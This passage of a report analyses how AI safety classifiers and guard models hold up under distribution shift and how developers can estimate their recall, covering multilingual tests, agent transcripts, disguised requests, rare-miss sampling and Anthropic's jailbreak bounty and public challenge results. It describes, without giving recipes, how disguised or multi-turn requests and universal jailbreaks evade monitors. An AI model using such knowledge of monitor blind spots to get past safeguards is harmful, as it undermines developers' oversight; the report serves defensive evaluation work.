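Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. The share ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cut-off. Fomin did this analysis for only these two models.

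Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the drop in AUC. Deleting Llama's 14 shortcut features changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much of the same information. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed average accuracy by −1.75 to +0.7 points. The worst remedy removed the parts of the internal state that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy on one set of email attacks by 21 points but lowered it on the tool-result injections by 34 points, so those parts evidently also carried information about harm.

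*CorrectGuard* (2026) had more success by keeping the guard models unchanged and using a second model to predict their mistakes. It also withheld one dataset at a time. The most consistent method was to give a language model worked examples in its prompt. The language model's predictions were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate than assuming that the guard model was always right. If the only verdicts are "harmful" and "harmless", reversing every verdict that the second model predicts is wrong would improve the guard's accuracy by the same amount. The benefit was generally smaller for more accurate guard models.

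### A contest with very different test data

PAN 2026, a text-analysis competition, included a task in which entrants had to judge whether an AI model's reasoning in response to a request was safe. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes one entrant's fine-tuned version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model. Its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes) was 0.834 in validation and 0.448 on the test. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two classes were equally common.

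The training examples averaged 40 to 56 reasoning steps and were in one language, while the test examples averaged five steps and were in more than 15 languages. Because length and language both changed, the result does not show which mattered more. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies scored lower in validation (0.793) but higher on the test (0.500), so choosing by validation score would have meant picking the classifier that did worse on the test.

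Condrey did better by splitting the task into two questions that depend less on the format. He used Claude Sonnet to judge whether the request was harmful, and a list of more than 100 text patterns in 22 languages to detect a refusal. An example counted as unsafe if the request was harmful and there was no refusal, which gave a score of 0.64. Adding the votes of other language-model classifiers raised the score to 0.66. The winning team scored 0.75.

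### Other languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guard models in English and ten African languages. The team started with questions written by experts from six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers. GPT-5 wrote a short safety policy for each question, and two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke the policy. The team translated these with Google Translate and dropped the poorer translations, which left 2,307 test items in the African languages. The table shows F1 scores.

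| Guard model | All in English | Only conversation translated | Conversation and policy translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97% | 85% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95% | 81% | 52% |
| CultureGuard | 87% | 70% | 67% |
| DynaGuard | 82% | 68% | 75% |
| Qwen Guard 8B | 64% | 30% | 42% |
| PolyGuard | 58% | 61% | 61% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50% | 45% | 38% |
| NeMoGuard | 37% | 2% | 1% |

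Seven of the eight classifiers did worse when everything was translated. Keeping the policy in English is an easy remedy for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, which scored 29 points higher that way, but DynaGuard and Qwen Guard did better with a translated policy. Translation errors may explain some of the drop, since native speakers checked only 80 items in four languages. The test covers harms such as misinformation, stereotypes and hate speech, and provides little evidence about weapons.

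The main models from the leading developers no longer show much of a safety gap between languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual safety test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in languages with little training text was within one percentage point of the rate in widely used languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations on the same set of questions, and 22 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training text.

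Both studies tested the answers of main models, not the performance of classifiers. But a classifier fine-tuned from a recent main model, like the second stage of Anthropic's cascade, probably keeps much of that model's language ability. Anthropic also translates its training examples. So language is likely a smaller problem for such a classifier than for most open guard models.

### Long prompts, long conversations and disguised requests

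Google's work on probes for cyberattack requests is the closest thing to a public test of a developer's own classifiers on data unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes without any long prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, conversations that become malicious over several messages, and requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to disguise their purpose. The table shows miss rates.

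| Classifier | Short prompts | Very long prompts | Multi-turn conversations | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 14% | 99% | 63% | 48% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 43% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 29% | 36% |
| Google's selected probe | 9% | 3% | 26% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 9% | 6% | 14% | 21% |

The first two probes fail on long prompts because they average over all the tokens, so a short harmful passage hardly affects the score. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This cut the miss rate on long prompts from 88% to 3%, while false alarms on long harmless prompts rose from almost none to 1.2%. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better, but training then took 22 times as much compute.

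Neither remedy did much to improve detection of disguised requests. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, missed a fifth of them. These requests had been rewritten only once, without feedback from the classifier, so a user who keeps revising a blocked request would presumably evade it more often. The miss rates would be lower at a threshold that flagged more requests, since Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of misses.

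### Agents that use tools

Some of the largest drops occur when guard models built for chat judge transcripts of AI agents. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested the smallest version of Qwen Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters. Its F1 was between 75% and 85% on four sets of ordinary prompts, but 10% on *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent transcripts. The 4-billion-parameter version, the size that ranked first in the 14-model comparison, scored 8%, and Llama Guard 3 scored 7%. If at least half of its flags are correct, a model with an F1 of 10% catches only about 5% of the unsafe transcripts.

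Models can judge the transcripts to some extent. AgentDoG, a guard model made for agent transcripts, scored 71%, GPT-5.2 scored 67%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62%.

Pham and colleagues greatly reduced the loss with a fairly small dataset, which they made by having a language model rewrite 1,000 safety cases in other formats, including conversations and logs of one or several agents. Ordinary training on these examples raised the small Qwen Guard's score from 10% to 47%. A training method that also teaches the model to treat different versions of a case alike and to be less overconfident raised it to 66%. Scores on ordinary prompts and answers hardly changed. The training logs were synthetic, so the gain might be smaller on logs from real agents.

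The training also made the model's confidence more reliable. On ATBench, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 49 points to 8. Reliable confidence matters most in the first stage of a cascade, where scores are used to decide what gets a second check.

A classifier trained on agent data can still perform poorly on some kinds of agent tasks. *ToolSafe* (2026) tested classifiers on individual tool calls. Its specialized guard model had a recall of 78% on one set of agent logs, compared with 63% for GPT-4o. On another set, its recall was 53%, compared with 99% for GPT-4o.

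### Jailbreaks that change over time

For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Weekly retraining prevented most of this loss. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period without retraining and 99.7% with it. Retraining on the detector's own verdicts on each week's prompts worked as well as retraining on new human labels, provided the detector started with enough human-labeled data. When it started with only one week of such data, and with a looser false-positive limit of 0.3%, the detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks if retrained on its own verdicts and 99.8% if retrained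 on human labels.

A detector retrained on its own verdicts also can't learn to catch attacks that it consistently labels as harmless. When Piet and colleagues tried two types of automated attack that were absent from their data, the retrained detector caught 10% and 14% of the successful attempts. A separate monitor, which checked whether a suspicious prompt's method also worked with other harmful questions, caught 51% and 79%. Its false-positive rate of about 1% is too high for automatic blocking, but the monitor could be useful for finding new attacks to add to the training data.

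The gradual change in this dataset is partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts were sampled from just 76 methods on one website, according to each method's popularity at the time. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. The 5.5% miss rate therefore reflects changes in which jailbreaks were popular, and attackers who respond to being blocked could make the detector's performance decline faster.

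### Do these losses apply to developers' own classifiers?

Except for Google's probes, the classifiers in these experiments are small research models or open guard models. Few of the tests concern weapons. The two datasets of direct harmful requests make up less than 1% of the prompts in Fomin's collection. Fomin also trained the probes on public datasets that were never meant to be combined.

Developers have better data and can retrain often. Anthropic generates harmful and harmless examples in the same way, which removes the easiest kind of shortcut. Some risk remains because the conversations from contractors come from a distinct source and are all labeled harmless. Developers can also add examples from their own traffic, including long prompts and agent logs, before a gap becomes as large as the one Pham and colleagues found.

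The classifiers that guard frontier models therefore probably don't suffer losses of the same size, but they have the same underlying problem. Google trained its probes on data from experts and real traffic, and the one it selected still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks even though its training data included such conversations. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have not published a comparable test that withholds whole topics, languages or formats from training. OpenAI's monitor had a recall of 94.8% for biology on one difficult test set, but there is no public figure for how much lower its recall would be on a kind of request missing from the training data.

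## Estimating what a classifier misses in live traffic

A developer can't calculate a classifier's recall from its logs of live traffic, which would otherwise be the ideal test because it contains the exchanges the classifier has to judge. Staff review only the exchanges that the classifier flagged, so they learn how many flags were correct but not how many exchanges it should have flagged and didn't.

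### Ten misses in ten million exchanges

Suppose a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.05% false-positive rate screens 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. These numbers are hypothetical, but Anthropic's 2026 cascade flagged a similar share of traffic.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 5,000 | 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 9,994,910 | 10,000,000 |

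If staff review all 5,090 flagged exchanges, they find 90 harmful ones, a precision of 1.8%. They can't calculate recall, because they don't know that the traffic contained 100 harmful exchanges. If it had contained 1,000 and the classifier had caught the same 90, recall would be 9%, but the review would give the same result.

Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged exchanges is unlikely to find any of the 10 misses unless the sample is very large. A sample of 10,000 would contain 0.01 misses on average, so about 99 out of 100 such reviews would find none. Staff would have to read about 2.6 million exchanges to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Finding no misses in a sample of 10,000 is also weak evidence that the classifier misses little, because that result is consistent with up to about 3,000 misses in the whole traffic, and therefore with a recall as low as 3%.

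Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how the number of labels needed depends on the base rate. If staff label a random sample of all traffic, the number is approximately

labels needed = recall × (1 − recall) ÷ (standard error² × base rate),

where the standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. For a recall of 90% and a standard error of 3 percentage points, the answer here is 10 million, which is all the traffic. Accuracy is much cheaper to estimate because its formula does not include the base rate, but it is nearly useless for this purpose. The classifier in the example is 99.95% accurate, and one that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate.

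Ordinary monitoring tools don't solve the problem either. According to *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), they track changes in a deployed classifier's inputs, its scores or an estimate of its accuracy made without labels. These measures can show a developer that traffic has changed, but ten low-scoring harmful exchanges in 10 million would hardly affect them.

### How many harmful examples a test needs

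A developer can avoid the search for rare misses by testing the classifier on known harmful examples. The size of the test then limits what a good result can show. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of seeing no misses in n independent examples is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

If a classifier's true miss rate is about 3/n, a test of n harmful examples has a 5% chance of finding no misses. Statisticians therefore use the "rule of three", which says that when a test finds no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For a classifier that catches all 60 harmful examples in a test, that upper limit is about 5%.

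| Recall to demonstrate | Harmful examples needed with no misses | Needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 60 | about 95 |
| 99% | about 300 | about 475 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,750 |

The examples have to be independent. If a developer writes six requests and rewords each one ten times, the test has 60 items, but if the classifier treats all versions of a request alike, only six of them are independent. A perfect score would then be consistent with a miss rate of up to 39%.

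Imperfect scores are also less precise when they come from fewer examples. OpenAI reported a recall of 94.8% for GPT-5.6's biology monitor without giving the size of the test set. The 95% confidence interval would be about 89% to 98% with 100 harmful examples, and about 93% to 96% with 1,000.

At the base rate in the example, collecting 3,000 harmful exchanges would mean finding every one in about 300 million exchanges. Developers therefore rely heavily on examples from red teams, experts and language models. The rule of three then applies only to the kinds of harmful requests in the test, and doesn't account for any drop in the classifier's performance from distribution shift.

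The same limitation presumably applies to methods that set a threshold to guarantee a maximum miss rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes such a method, and its authors knew of no existing monitoring tool for language models that offered this guarantee.

### Reviewers' false alarms can outnumber real misses

So far the example has assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. They give the effect of reviewers' errors as

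measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate),

where r is the share of violations that reviewers recognize and f is the share of harmless items that they wrongly mark as violations. When violations are rare, f matters far more than r. If 0.1% of items break the rules and reviewers wrongly mark 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the violations they report are false.

Misses by a safety classifier are much rarer than that. Reviewers with the same f who read 10,000 unflagged exchanges would report about 10 misses, even though the expected number of real misses in that sample is 0.01. Scaling their reports up to all the traffic would give an estimate of about 10,000 misses and a recall below 1%.

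If the developer knows r and f, it can correct the measured rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f).

But in the example only one unflagged exchange in a million is harmful, so even a tiny error in f would ruin the correction. Having experts recheck every reported miss is more practical. Similarly, when Pinterest's estimate changes unexpectedly, it sends the items that most influenced the result to specialists, who typically find that false reports concern borderline content. For weapons, many of these cases would probably be dual-use questions.

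Pinterest uses a language model for most of its labeling, which cut the cost of labels at least tenfold. With the same savings, a developer could label 100,000 unflagged exchanges for the cost of 10,000, but the sample would still contain only 0.1 misses on average.

### Oversampling suspicious traffic

Staff can make better use of a limited number of reviews by concentrating them on exchanges that look suspicious, then correcting for the uneven sampling. Each miss they find is weighted by 1 divided by its chance of selection. If staff review half of the exchanges in a group, each miss found there counts as two.

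Suppose most of the 10 misses scored just below the threshold, and the developer divides 10,000 reviews as follows.

| Unflagged exchanges | Number | Misses | Reviewed | Misses found, on average | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 10,000 | 6 | 5,000 | 3 | 2 |
| Medium scores | 100,000 | 3 | 4,000 | 0.12 | 25 |
| Low scores | 9,884,910 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | about 9,885 |

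This review finds about 300 times as many misses as a random sample of the same size, but its estimate of recall is no more reliable. In a typical review, staff find three high-scoring misses and no others. They then estimate 6 misses in total and a recall of 94%, which is slightly too high. About once in 10,000 reviews, they happen to pick the low-scoring miss and estimate nearly 9,900 misses and a recall below 1%. The estimated number of misses is correct on average only because these rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates. Its standard error is about 100 misses, the same as for random sampling.

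In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, Liu (2019) derives a better way to divide the reviews, using YouTube's search for videos that break its rules. The chance of reviewing an item should be proportional to the square root of the harm rate at its score, so a group with 100 times the harm rate gets 10 times the sampling rate. In the example, about 80% of the reviews would go to low-scoring items, because there are so many of them. The standard error would fall to about 39 misses, still four times the actual number of misses.

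For harm this rare, oversampling is a good way to find misses to learn from, but 10,000 reviews are too few to measure recall. Oversampling works much better for more common violations. At Pinterest, it raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times across three policy areas. Marchant and Rubinstein tested it on a dataset in which about 1 item in 1,000 was positive, and random sampling gave a mean squared error at least ten times as large for the same number of labels. By Liu's rule of thumb, estimating a rate to within 20% of its true value takes about 100 positive examples, but random samples for YouTube's rarer policies usually contained none.

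Reweighting is reliable only if every exchange has some chance of review. In a cascade, for example, a developer that samples only from exchanges that have a second-stage score can't find any of the misses of the first-stage probe. Liu recommends drawing 10% to 50% of the sample from ordinary traffic. With 10%, no item gets more than ten times the weight it would have in a random sample.

The score used for sampling also has to help find the misses. A classifier's own score is a poor guide to what it misses, since a well-disguised harmful request may score as low as a request for a recipe. A score from a different classifier would help if that classifier has different weaknesses. Sampling high-scoring items too heavily also makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting items by their score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but weighting them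 by the fourth power of the score made it 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score did.

Two practical problems can make the results look better than they are. First, if staff start with the highest scores and run out of time, the unreviewed exchanges will mostly have low scores, so treating the finished reviews as the whole sample biases the estimate. Liu reduces this bias by calculating the harm rate separately for each range of scores and weighting each rate by that range's share of the traffic. Second, the estimate can look too precise, because when a review happens to find no misses among the low scores, the usual standard error formula treats that group as if it had none. In the example, staff who found three high-scoring misses would calculate a standard error of 2 to 3 misses, when the real one is about 100.

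### Comparing the catches of two classifiers

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and checking how many of a later catch are marked. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate the number of harmful exchanges from the overlap between those flagged by two classifiers.

Suppose the 90 catches in the example came from two classifiers. Classifier A caught 80, classifier B caught 70, and 60 of these were the same exchanges. A therefore caught 60 of B's 70, which suggests that A's recall is about 86%. If A's 80 catches are 86% of all harmful exchanges, the total is

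80 × 70 ÷ 60 ≈ 93.

Together, the two classifiers found 90 different harmful exchanges, so the estimate implies that both missed about three more. Staff only have to review flagged exchanges to calculate it, which takes far less work than searching through the rest.

The calculation is valid only if A is as likely to catch the exchanges that B misses as the ones that B catches. In the example, the estimate of 93 is too low, because the real total is 100, including ten exchanges that both A and B missed. The usual 95% interval ends at about 98, so sampling error does not explain the gap. A and B miss some of the same exchanges, perhaps because both fail on the same kind of disguise. If the traffic contained another 900 exchanges disguised in a way that neither could detect, the estimate would still be 93.

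GPT-5.6's cybersecurity monitor shows how large this error can be. It checks both requests and answers, and the two checks tend to miss the same exchanges. The monitor's overall recall on OpenAI's labeled test set was 80.6%. If that figure counts every exchange that at least one check flagged, then 74.1% of the exchanges that should have been flagged were caught by both checks, and someone who saw only the flagged exchanges, without the labels, would estimate the monitor's recall at 99.9%.

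The estimate will instead be too high if one classifier specializes in biology and the other in cyberattacks, because they will have few catches in common. Capture-recapture is most useful when the two sources of catches work very differently, such as a classifier and an investigation of suspicious accounts.

A developer can also run a slower, more capable model over old traffic to look for what its classifier missed. Anthropic had to do something like this after discovering that its biology classifiers had not been running on the platforms where contractors chat with its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the gap lasted eleven months and covered about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and the logging of flags.

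Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors' red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is much stronger evidence than a small random review would provide. If staff had read 10,000 random exchanges and found nothing, up to about 40,000 harmful ones could have remained. But the strength of the search depends on Sonnet 5's recall, which can't be measured by reading only the transcripts it flagged.

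### Planting known harmful exchanges

A developer can measure recall more directly by adding harmful exchanges to live traffic and counting how many the classifier flags. Because the developer already knows these exchanges are harmful, it doesn't have to search the unflagged traffic for misses. If the classifier catches 300 out of 300, its recall on exchanges like these is probably at least 99%. Catching 3,000 out of 3,000 would be enough to demonstrate 99.9%, and those exchanges would make up only 0.03% of the traffic in the example.

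Planting harmful requests in live traffic tests the whole route that a request takes, including whether the classifier is switched on. A few planted requests a day on Anthropic's contractor platforms would have revealed the gap almost immediately, whereas a perfect score on an offline test set would not. Planted exchanges can also show how often human reviewers overlook harm, if the reviewers don't know which exchanges are planted.

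The weakness is that planted exchanges may be easier to detect than real misuse. If a developer planted only exchanges that the classifier had caught before, measured recall would be close to 100%, because the sample would leave out everything the classifier had missed. Better sources are new jailbreaks from red teams and cases that staff found through user reports or account investigations. Even these leave out methods that nobody at the company has discovered. The developer would also have to keep the planted exchanges out of its enforcement statistics and its training data. If the classifier were trained on them, the test would soon measure whether it had memorized them.

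Anthropic already had material for a test like this, because the contractors' red-teaming transcripts included deliberately harmful requests. Staff could have labeled a random sample of these transcripts to estimate the share of harmful ones that Sonnet 5 flagged.

### Rare outputs of the main model

Another source of uncertainty is the main model, which can answer the same request differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely token at every step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Many requests that seem safe in an ordinary test therefore have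 a small chance of getting a harmful answer.

Measuring such a small chance by brute force takes thousands of answers per request. Angell and colleagues instead make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal state towards harmful answers. They sample answers from this version and reweight them:

estimated probability of harm = average of [h × P(answer | real model) ÷ P(answer | unsafe version)],

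where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth. The estimates matched brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

The study did not test classifiers, but a developer could adapt its method by setting h to 1 only when an answer is harmful and the classifier lets it through. This would estimate the chance that a request gets past both the main model and the classifier, which matters because users can retry. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 per attempt, a user who tried 10,000 times without being banned would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

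The adaptation would need a judge that is better than the classifier, since a judge with the same blind spots would count missed harm as harmless. It would also need the probability of each answer under both versions of the main model, which a developer has but an outside tester usually doesn't.

A low estimate for one request is weak evidence about similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective, and the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. Estimates on one set of requests still predicted the worst case in a new set fairly well, but both sets came from the same collection of reworded requests.

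Predicting misses in live traffic would require a realistic sample of what users ask, including the few who are trying to cause harm. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates the chance of a policy violation per message in a large population of users, given the share who are adversarial. A developer would have to estimate that share separately, which is hard for the same reason that measuring recall is.

Reweighting can also fail badly when the unsafe version rarely produces the real model's typical failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) tested reweighting on models that had learned to avoid insecure code. On one task, the failures sampled from the unsafe version included none of the programs that accounted for the real model's failures. Two reweighted estimates were less than a fiftieth of the rate found by direct counting.

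Their alternative is to reverse the effect of safety training step by step until failures become common, then measure the failure rate and how quickly it changes. They extend that trend back to the real model, assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly. With about 1,000 labeled answers per estimate, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts, for rates down to about 1 in 100,000. On the task where reweighting failed, the estimate was only 31% too high. All the tests used one small open model and short pieces of code, so it is unclear whether the linear trend would hold for long answers about weapons, or for failures that also have to get past a classifier.

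## Human red teaming of protected models

The tests described so far use fixed examples, but a real attacker whose prompt fails will try another. Red teaming imitates this by letting people keep trying, and measures how many succeed and how long they take. Attacks on well-protected models rarely succeed, so most results rest on a handful of successes. The results also depend heavily on who did the testing and what counted as a success.

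### Anthropic's 2025 bounty program

Anthropic ran its first large red-teaming program for two months with HackerOne, which organizes rewards for finding security flaws. The program tested the prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic invited 405 people from 800 applications, including professors, experienced red teamers and motivated newcomers. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

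Testers had to find a single method that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions they got answered. To grade the answers, the team had a model without safety training answer the same questions, and turned the key facts in its answers into a checklist. Another language model counted how many of those facts each answer obtained by a tester contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the average for the model without safety training.

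None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, so the program found no universal jailbreak, though nine reports passed on more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unrestricted model gives, no report passed on more than five questions, and no tester passed on more than six even with all their reports combined.

The choice of questions mattered too. Testers got answers to the easiest question in more than 30 reports and to the hardest in only four, so ten easier questions might have produced a universal jailbreak. But the nine reports were probably less serious than they look. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring answers earned points for their length or answered a harmless version of the question. They concluded that the testers had mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers.

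Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours of red teaming is the low end of an estimate centered on 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The team calculated the estimate from activity logs and calibrated it against testers' self-reported hours, which may be too high. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours is consistent with a true rate of up to about one per 1,600 hours.

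### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to Sharma and colleagues, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

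The Decoder reported that on February 9, Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that someone had cleared every level but nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Four days later, Anthropic announced that one of the four participants had in fact used one. It judged a second participant's method borderline, because the participant had to feed the model parts of its previous answer and substantially change the method for some other questions. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal.

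The number of people who "broke" the system therefore depends on the definition.

| What counts as a break | People who managed it |
|---|---|
| An answer to the first question | 339 |
| Answers to all eight questions | 4 |
| All eight with one method, including the borderline case | 2 |
| All eight with one method, strictly judged | 1 |

The first row makes the system look worse than it was, because Anthropic apparently counted only participants who passed the first level, and the question at that level asked for safety precautions. But the gap between the second row and the last depends on a judgment about people who all got eight detailed answers.

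The automatic grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of all results. With only four successes, though, a single error could have mattered. The company regraded the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

The prototype may well have been stronger than the system in the public challenge, since it refused so much more, but the two results are also compatible with equally strong systems. If testers find a universal jailbreak once per 3,700 hours on average, a program of 4,720 hours will find none about 28% of the time.

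### Is a universal jailbreak the right thing to count?

When Anthropic published the first results, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected to the goal of a single universal jailbreak. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap.

Sharma and colleagues chose the stricter goal because they worry most about untrained people, who can't tell when an answer is wrong. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, and they use that rate in a simple model to illustrate how hard it is to get many good answers in a row. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

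That calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, as the team acknowledges. It also assumes that the attacker needs help with every step. A trained chemist who is stuck on one step needs only one good answer, and could spend days getting it. Counting universal jailbreaks is a sensible way to measure the risk from novices, but a count of zero is much less reassuring about people with expertise.

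In later tests, Anthropic also counts a partial success as a high-risk vulnerability if it passes on more than five of eight questions, by the same half-detail standard. The nine reports that passed on more than six of ten questions in 2025 would meet a similar cut-off. The program that found no universal jailbreak could therefore also have reported several high-risk vulnerabilities.

### Four systems compared

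In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues published results for four generations of Anthropic's classifiers. The table gives the number of high-risk vulnerabilities ("serious breaks") that paid testers found in each. The intervals show the true rates compatible with each count, if the breaks were independent.

| System | Serious breaks | Attempts | Breaks per million attempts | 95% interval | Live traffic refused |
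|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with activation probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the last system, which testers attacked for an estimated 1,736 hours, is the most robust of the four. It has the lowest rate, but one break is very little evidence, and the interval around that rate covers nearly the whole range of the others.

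A direct comparison of the first and last systems shows how weak the ranking is. Together they had 14 breaks, and 198,000 of the 893,000 attempts on them, or a share of s = 0.222, were against the last system. If both were equally hard to break, the probability that at most one of the 14 breaks would fall on the last system is

(1 − s)¹⁴ + 14 × s × (1 − s)¹³ ≈ 0.15.

A difference at least this large in the last system's favor would therefore occur by chance about one time in seven. For the exchange classifier against the oldest system, the probability is about one in four. For the last system's advantage over the oldest to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, testers would have had to find only one break in nearly 300,000 attempts on the last system.

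The evidence is better that the newer designs as a group improve on the oldest. They had 8 breaks in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the oldest, and the probability of a gap that large by chance is about 0.045. They also refused less live traffic, so the lower break rate doesn't come from blocking more. But the 0.045 figure assumes that breaks are independent, so the evidence is weaker if one skilled tester found several of the 13.

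The rules also changed between the second system and the third. Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave testers practice questions with their checklists. These changes should have made breaks easier to find or more worth looking for. But Anthropic also paid less for methods that answered only some of the questions, which may have led testers to report fewer partial breaks. And it stopped deducting attempts from a credit allowance, which probably encouraged testers to make more of them. That would lower the break rate per attempt even if the classifiers were no better. It's hard to tell which of these changes had the largest effect.

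The number of attempts depends on whose requests are counted. Cunningham and colleagues counted only requests from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for something else. This threshold would also exclude a careful tester who rarely triggered the classifiers.

Counting only universal jailbreaks changes the comparison again. Four of the 13 breaks in the oldest system were universal, and the exchange classifier had one universal jailbreak. Those are rates of 5.8 and 4.4 per million attempts, so the exchange classifier's advantage shrinks from a factor of 2.1 to 1.3. Testers in the program found no universal jailbreaks in the other two systems. For the last system, finding none in 198,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to 15 per million, more than twice the rate measured for the oldest system.

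The time testers took to break each system doesn't give a clear ranking either. Testers reported an average of 27 hours for the universal jailbreaks of the oldest system and 100 hours for the single universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier. Serious breaks of the two-stage cascade took 33 hours on average, and the only break of the last system took 30. Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest "minimum discovery time" of the four. But the fastest of 13 breaks will usually be quicker than a single break, even if the systems are equally strong.

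### What the bounty testers missed

Testers in the bounty program made 569,000 attempts against the two-stage cascade without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, as Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote. The bounty result therefore showed what those testers managed, not that no universal jailbreak existed. In February 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced that automated search had defeated classifiers that withstood human testers.

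The footnote doesn't mention the last system, but *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary Anthropic published with the paper, reports that no red teamer had "yet discovered" a universal jailbreak for it. This covers tests up to January 2026, when the system had received about a third as many attempts as the cascade before it.

According to the same summary, testers of the first generation found one universal jailbreak, but other counts are possible. Participants in the 2025 bounty program found none in the prototype, those in the public challenge found one in a different version, and later testers found four in Anthropic's reimplementation of the same design. Each of these three counts is correct for its system and group of testers, so a claim that a classifier has "one known universal jailbreak" needs to specify both.

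### Hours to a break in government tests

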